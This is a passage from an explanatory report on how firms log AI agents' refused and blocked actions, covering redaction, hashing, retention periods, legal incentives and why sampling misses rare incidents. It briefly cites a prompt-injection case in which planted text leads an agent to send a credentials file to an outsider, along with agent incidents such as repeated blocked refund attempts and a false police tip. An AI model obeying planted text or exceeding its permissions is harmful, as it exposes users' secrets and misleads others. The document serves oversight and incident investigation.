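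This design loses information whenever the firm misjudges which tools are risky. The calendar assistant's refused salary request was only a lookup, and one of the earliest signs of trouble at OpenAI was a failed attempt to fetch outside files. Keeping the full content of every refused call would preserve the salary request, but the firm would still lose the details of permitted lookups that turned out to matter.

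### Secrets and personal data in blocked calls

A blocked call can be more sensitive than a permitted one, because its contents may be the reason for the block. The shop's agent, for example, tried to e-mail a courier a delivery list with customers' phone numbers. A log that keeps the whole e-mail stores a second copy of those numbers, where more employees may be able to read them. Chen and colleagues describe a worse case, in which planted text leads an agent to read a file of access credentials and send it to an outsider. A full record of that call would contain the credentials.

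The firm has several ways to limit the exposure:

| What the log keeps | What an investigator loses |
|---|---|
| The e-mail with each number replaced by "[phone number]" | Whose numbers they were, and anything the filter removed by mistake |
| A hash in place of each number | Any number that nobody can supply or guess |
| The full e-mail in a separate store that few people can open | Time, because someone has to approve access |

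Redaction software can also miss a secret in an unusual format, so a redacted log still needs protection.

An investigator who gets a number from another source can still check it against a hash. The audit trail uses this method for customers. Brokers submit a transformed version of each social security number, and a regulator who already has the number can use it to look up the customer's code.

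Keeping only hashes of the stolen credentials would have hampered the investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI could have checked a credential that Hugging Face supplied, but it would have had no reason to contact Hugging Face. Adding a plain label, such as "Hugging Face credential", would have given it that reason without storing the secret.

An ordinary hash is too weak to protect a social security number, which has only a billion possible values. Mixing a secret key into the hash stops anyone without the key from testing guesses. But people who hold the key can still test them, and if the firm loses the key, nobody can check whether a number matches a hash in the log.

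Storing sensitive data separately keeps the most evidence. According to SEC documents, the audit trail kept personal details apart from transactions from the start. An agent's operator could likewise put each action's arguments in a restricted store and only their hash in the main log. The operator could delete the arguments when their retention period ends without breaking the log's hash chain. An investigator could then still check whether a suspected text matches the hash, but could no longer read the original.

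### Drafts that a user never sent

Records of some uncompleted actions can reveal what a user considered but decided against. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to write a resignation e-mail, reads it at the approval prompt and clicks "No". The harness has already received the call, so a log that keeps all arguments would contain the e-mail, and the employer could read it.

Facebook once recorded when people abandoned posts, but it did not collect what they had written. *Self-Censorship on Facebook* (Das and Kramer, 2013) studied 3.9 million users over 17 days in July 2012. Code in the browser detected when someone typed at least five characters into a post or comment and did not share it within ten minutes. The code sent Facebook only a yes-or-no value.

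This was enough to show that 71% of users had abandoned at least one post or comment. Users dropped 33% of posts but only 13% of comments, and they dropped posts to groups more often than posts on a friend's page. But the data couldn't show why, because it didn't distinguish between someone interrupted by a phone call, someone who thought better of an insult, and someone who posted after eleven minutes. Das and Kramer turned to an earlier study, in which 18 users kept diaries, for people's reasons.

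Leaving out the text did not remove every privacy concern. An article in the Minnesota Star Tribune complained that things people choose not to share "aren't entirely private". The complaint is reasonable, because a yes-or-no value stored with a name and a place could reveal that someone had begun a comment on a particular photo. The researchers reduced that risk by analysing the data anonymously.

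For the resignation letter, the log could record that the user rejected an e-mail, along with the time and the tool, and leave out the address and text. But the user might have rejected the e-mail because it gave the wrong date, and the firm would then lose evidence of the agent's mistake. A short list of reasons beside the "No" button would recover some of that evidence, if people used it. If a policy check had also refused the e-mail, the firm would have more reason to keep the text in the restricted store.

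### Legal liability and the incentive to record less

A firm's lawyers may object that a log of refusals is a list of warnings the firm received. Regulators did use Citigroup's unescalated alerts as evidence of weak controls. Lawsuits can also force a company to keep records it would otherwise delete. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to do this with ChatGPT conversations, because news publishers suing the company wanted them as evidence.

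Records can also help the firm. Citigroup's records showed that a data feed had failed, which partly explained the trader's mistake. A shop that can prove its check blocked a payment is in a better position than one that has only its employees' word. Whether records help more than they hurt will vary from firm to firm, so some will conclude that they are safer recording less.

Firms can reduce the legal risk by recording facts, not conclusions. "Denied: refund above $400, no approval" is accurate whatever the agent's reasons were, while "agent attempted fraud" is an accusation that may be wrong. Reviewers then need a separate case file for their suspicions, which may be the first sign of a pattern.

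A deletion schedule set in advance also helps, because it is hard to accuse a firm of hiding evidence if it deletes every record at the same age. The firm must be able to suspend the schedule when it learns of an incident or a lawsuit. Even so, the schedule will delete evidence of anything nobody has noticed by then.

Neither measure removes the incentive to record less. If two firms' agents behave identically and only one firm logs refusals, that firm will appear to have more problems. Customers or regulators could require the same minimum fields from both and treat a missing log as a failure in itself, but firms may then record only the minimum.

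### How long to keep the records

The minimum retention period is six months under the AI Act and five years under the EU's trading rules, while the US audit trail now keeps most data for three years. Model providers often delete data much sooner. In 2025, under their standard terms for developer interfaces, OpenAI and Anthropic generally deleted customers' inputs and outputs within about 30 days, with exceptions for matters such as suspected abuse. These terms vary by product and contract, so a firm shouldn't rely on its provider for an old copy of a refusal.

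The table compares these periods with the delays in the 2026 incidents and shows which records would still have existed when someone began looking.

| Record | Age when someone looked | 30 days | Six months | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's alert of 27 June | About three weeks | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| The false police tip | 72 days | Deleted | Kept | Kept |
| Anthropic's earliest April incident | About three months | Deleted | Kept | Kept |
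| Anthropic's January incident | About seven months | Deleted | Deleted | Kept |

Six months would have been about a month too short for the January incident. These are only the cases that someone found, so the true delays may be longer.

A firm could delete full arguments and transcripts after a year or two and keep short entries, with hashes, for five years. The SEC similarly set retention periods of six months for market makers' options quotes and three years for most other data. An investigator looking at an old case would then know that the check blocked a refund and under which rule, but could no longer reread the conversation that led to it.

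### Why sampling misses rare events

Firms that monitor software often keep a random sample of its activity, which works well for measuring performance. If the firm in the storage estimate kept 1% of its 500,000 daily calls, it would have 5,000. If 2% of all calls failed, the failure rate in that sample would usually be between 1.6% and 2.4%.

The same sample would be nearly useless for investigating an incident. If a firm keeps a share q of its sessions and k of them contain the event that matters, the chance of losing all k is

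P(lose all) = (1 − q)ᵏ

Anthropic found four serious incidents in a search of about 481 million transcripts. If each incident had appeared in only one transcript, a 1% sample would have missed all four about 96% of the time.

Sampling individual calls also breaks the links between attempts. The shop's log has four refund calls, and a 1% sample would contain all four only once in 100 million such episodes. Sampling whole sessions keeps the attempts together, but the firm still loses 99% of sessions.

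A better method is to wait until each session ends before deciding whether to keep its record. The firm keeps every session that includes a refusal, an error, a retry or a high-risk tool, and a sample of the rest. It must count the two groups separately, or its failure rates will be far too high. It also loses most sessions in which something went wrong without triggering the rule. For example, the session that produced the false police tip would have been kept only by chance unless the firm had classed filling in public web forms as high-risk.
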